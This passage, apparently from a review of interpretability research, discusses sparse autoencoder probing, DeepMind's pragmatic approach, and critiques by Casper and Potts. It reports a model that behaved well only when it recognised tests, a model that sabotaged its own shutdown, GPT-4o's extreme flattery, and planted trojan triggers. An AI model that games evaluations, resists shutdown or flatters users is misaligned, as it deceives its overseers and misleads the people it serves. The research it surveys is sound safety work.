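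Both results are strong evidence against using an SAE to detect a concept that somebody can already name and label. One reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), a commentary by researchers from the second project, reasonably objected that the project used the same layer for every task, although a concept might be spread over many features at that layer and captured by a few at another. This would hurt the SAE probe more than the ordinary one, which can combine any number of directions.

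### What a failed probe proves

The results caused an argument about what SAEs were for. Sam Marks, whose work on removing bias from a classifier was one of the early successes, doubted that probing was a fair test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with a feature for every concept, might not produce a probe that works better on new data. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

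Neel Nanda replied that this test was only one of his reasons. SAEs had also failed at other practical tasks, such as unlearning, researchers kept finding missing or distorted features, and the few successes seemed contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them. He also thought the size of the gap mattered, because if a dictionary has captured the concept of harmful intent, a probe that uses it should at least come close.

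One commenter suggested that the model may have its own concept that closely but not exactly matches the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. An SAE that had found the model's concept would score worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the model's concept is the one that helps explain its behaviour. To check for this, the commenter proposed predicting whether the model will refuse a request, or what else it will do, rather than how a person would label the prompt, which seems a better test of understanding.

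Marks also thought a simple alternative that worked well could count against interpretability in general. His own example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies too much on gender. A person could find the SAE features related to gender and switch them off, without labelled examples of gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expected SAE features to help where no such shortcut exists.

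Hardly anyone in the exchange claimed that SAEs were worthless. Another participant compared them to clustering, which can group data usefully without uncovering its "true" structure. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave later that year, Nanda said that SAEs are "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already has a concept in mind. The Claude 3 Sonnet results fit this division well.

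The evidence since then doesn't settle how much SAEs help with discovery. In 2026, as described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on several common tests. Those tests don't measure discovery directly, but they had been used to argue that SAE features are meaningful. Marks's group had run an auditing game, in which researchers try to find a hidden problem trained into a model. In that game, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs, but it requires access to the data, which the makers of most open-weight models don't publish.

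A fairer comparison would time how long teams take to find the right explanation for a puzzling behaviour, with some using SAEs and others using prompts and probes. *The Circuits Research Landscape* proposes measuring this time. The comparison would test both speed and understanding, because a fast but wrong explanation wouldn't count.

### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Nanda's team later applied the same lesson to its other work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead choose problems that matter for AI safety. Each project needs a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run today and that tracks the larger goal. The team also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They should invent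 new methods only when those fail.

The team's leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on test-like prompts and on prompts like those of real users. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

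The experiment gave Anthropic a practical reason to distrust a reassuring result, and it required access to the model's activations. Someone who could only read the model's answers might have suspected the problem, but would have had to make the tests more realistic, which is slow and may not stop a capable model from recognizing them. The experiment didn't require a dictionary or an attribution graph, since an access library can do the subtraction in a few lines of code. The method only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests, so the true rate may differ from 8%.

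In another case, the team didn't need the model's internals. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2025 that a model had sabotaged its own shutdown while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused, treating the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task. In a controlled experiment that varied only the prompt, the team then told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the problems, and the resistance disappeared.

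This approach could also discourage the kind of work that found planning in poems. One critic commented on *A Pragmatic Vision* that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that asking for a practical benefit steers people away from important science. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Nanda's team leaves room for curiosity, but it aims to check after two weeks whether the work has led to anything it can test objectively. Two weeks is short for an idea that needs a newly trained transcoder. Barez and colleagues still treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research directions in their 2026 survey, so DeepMind's change of direction hasn't settled the debate.

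### Whether tools choose the questions

Shared tools may lead researchers to choose questions that the tools make easy to answer. DeepMind's history with SAEs supports this. For the first half of 2024, the team tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, because it could measure progress on that goal. Nanda now thinks he learned little from those months. The team learned much more when it asked what an SAE could do that other methods couldn't.

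Researchers who use open circuit-tracing tools face similar pressures. The groups in the joint review studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-2, for which they had transcoders. The public library also supported Qwen3-4B, but anyone studying a model without transcoders would have had to train them first. Each graph covers a single prompt and describes the answer in terms of separate features, which may be why the addition circuit looked like a lookup table. These are stronger examples of such pressures than the survey of model choice in the previous section, whose results could be explained in several other ways.

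Popular tools can also draw attention away from good alternatives. One researcher commented on the DeepMind post that his group had tested several simple methods in 2023 and found that subtracting the average activation for one class from the average for another worked well for both classification and steering. The results were one figure in a larger paper and got little notice while interest in SAEs was growing. Anthropic later used almost the same subtraction on Sonnet 4.5. This is one researcher's account of his own neglected result, but the timing is plausible.

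There is also evidence that tools don't lock researchers into one approach. The researchers in the rhyme experiment started with the wrong hypothesis and used the tool to correct it. DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority even after spending heavily on Gemma Scope. The most widely used tools, the access libraries, aren't tied to a particular theory, since the same hook can feed an SAE or a linear probe. The risk of lock-in seems greater for dictionaries and viewers, which have assumptions about the right unit of explanation built into them. Somebody could measure it by comparing the questions researchers ask about a model before and after a public dictionary for it appears.

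### Casper's criticism and the replies

In 2023, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued more broadly that interpretability research had produced few practical tools that could compete with other methods, and that engineers rarely used its tools in real applications. One database already listed 5,199 papers on the subject, but in his view that number showed only that many people were interested in it.

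Casper blamed weak evaluation. Some researchers would look at what activated a neuron, think of a plausible explanation and treat it as a conclusion. Others tested their method on the same quantity it was trained to optimise. To get an unbiased sample, Casper examined all four papers at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in the title, and judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value.

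Casper and several colleagues also built a harder test. They planted 12 trojans (hidden triggers that make a network misbehave), gave people the output of nine interpretability methods, and asked them to pick the right trigger from several options. Some methods did much better than others, but even the good ones had success rates below 50% on average. Combining all nine worked best, which supports his view that researchers should use methods together instead of looking for one that does everything.

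Four papers are a small sample, and Casper criticised interpretability as a whole, before most of the tools in this reference existed. Some of his complaints are now out of date. He objected that researchers worked mostly on toy networks, but Anthropic has since traced circuits in models it sells. He also asked for benchmarks, and the field now has several. Other complaints have held up. People still spend hours reading a single attribution graph, and the SAE research of early 2024 made the mistake he had warned about, because the team judged its dictionaries by the quantities that training optimised.

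In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts answers criticisms like these without naming Casper. He argues that interpretability has already improved AI systems. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising a network to design a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue earlier patterns, led to better state space models, a rival to the transformer. Researchers also improved vision transformers after discovering that these models needed spare tokens to store information.

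These examples show that interpretability has influenced people outside the field, which a count of papers can't show. But Potts chose them to make his case, and he defines interpretability broadly enough to include almost any careful study of how networks behave. They are also weak evidence that shared tools helped, because Zeiler and Fergus developed their own method and Potts doesn't claim that any of the improvements depended on a public library or dictionary.

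On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 later that year comes close to what he was asking for, because it changed how the company could interpret a safety test. Potts would still rely mainly on behavioural tests if his livelihood depended on judging a model's near-term risks. He would invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. That point is already closer with a model that can detect when it is being tested.
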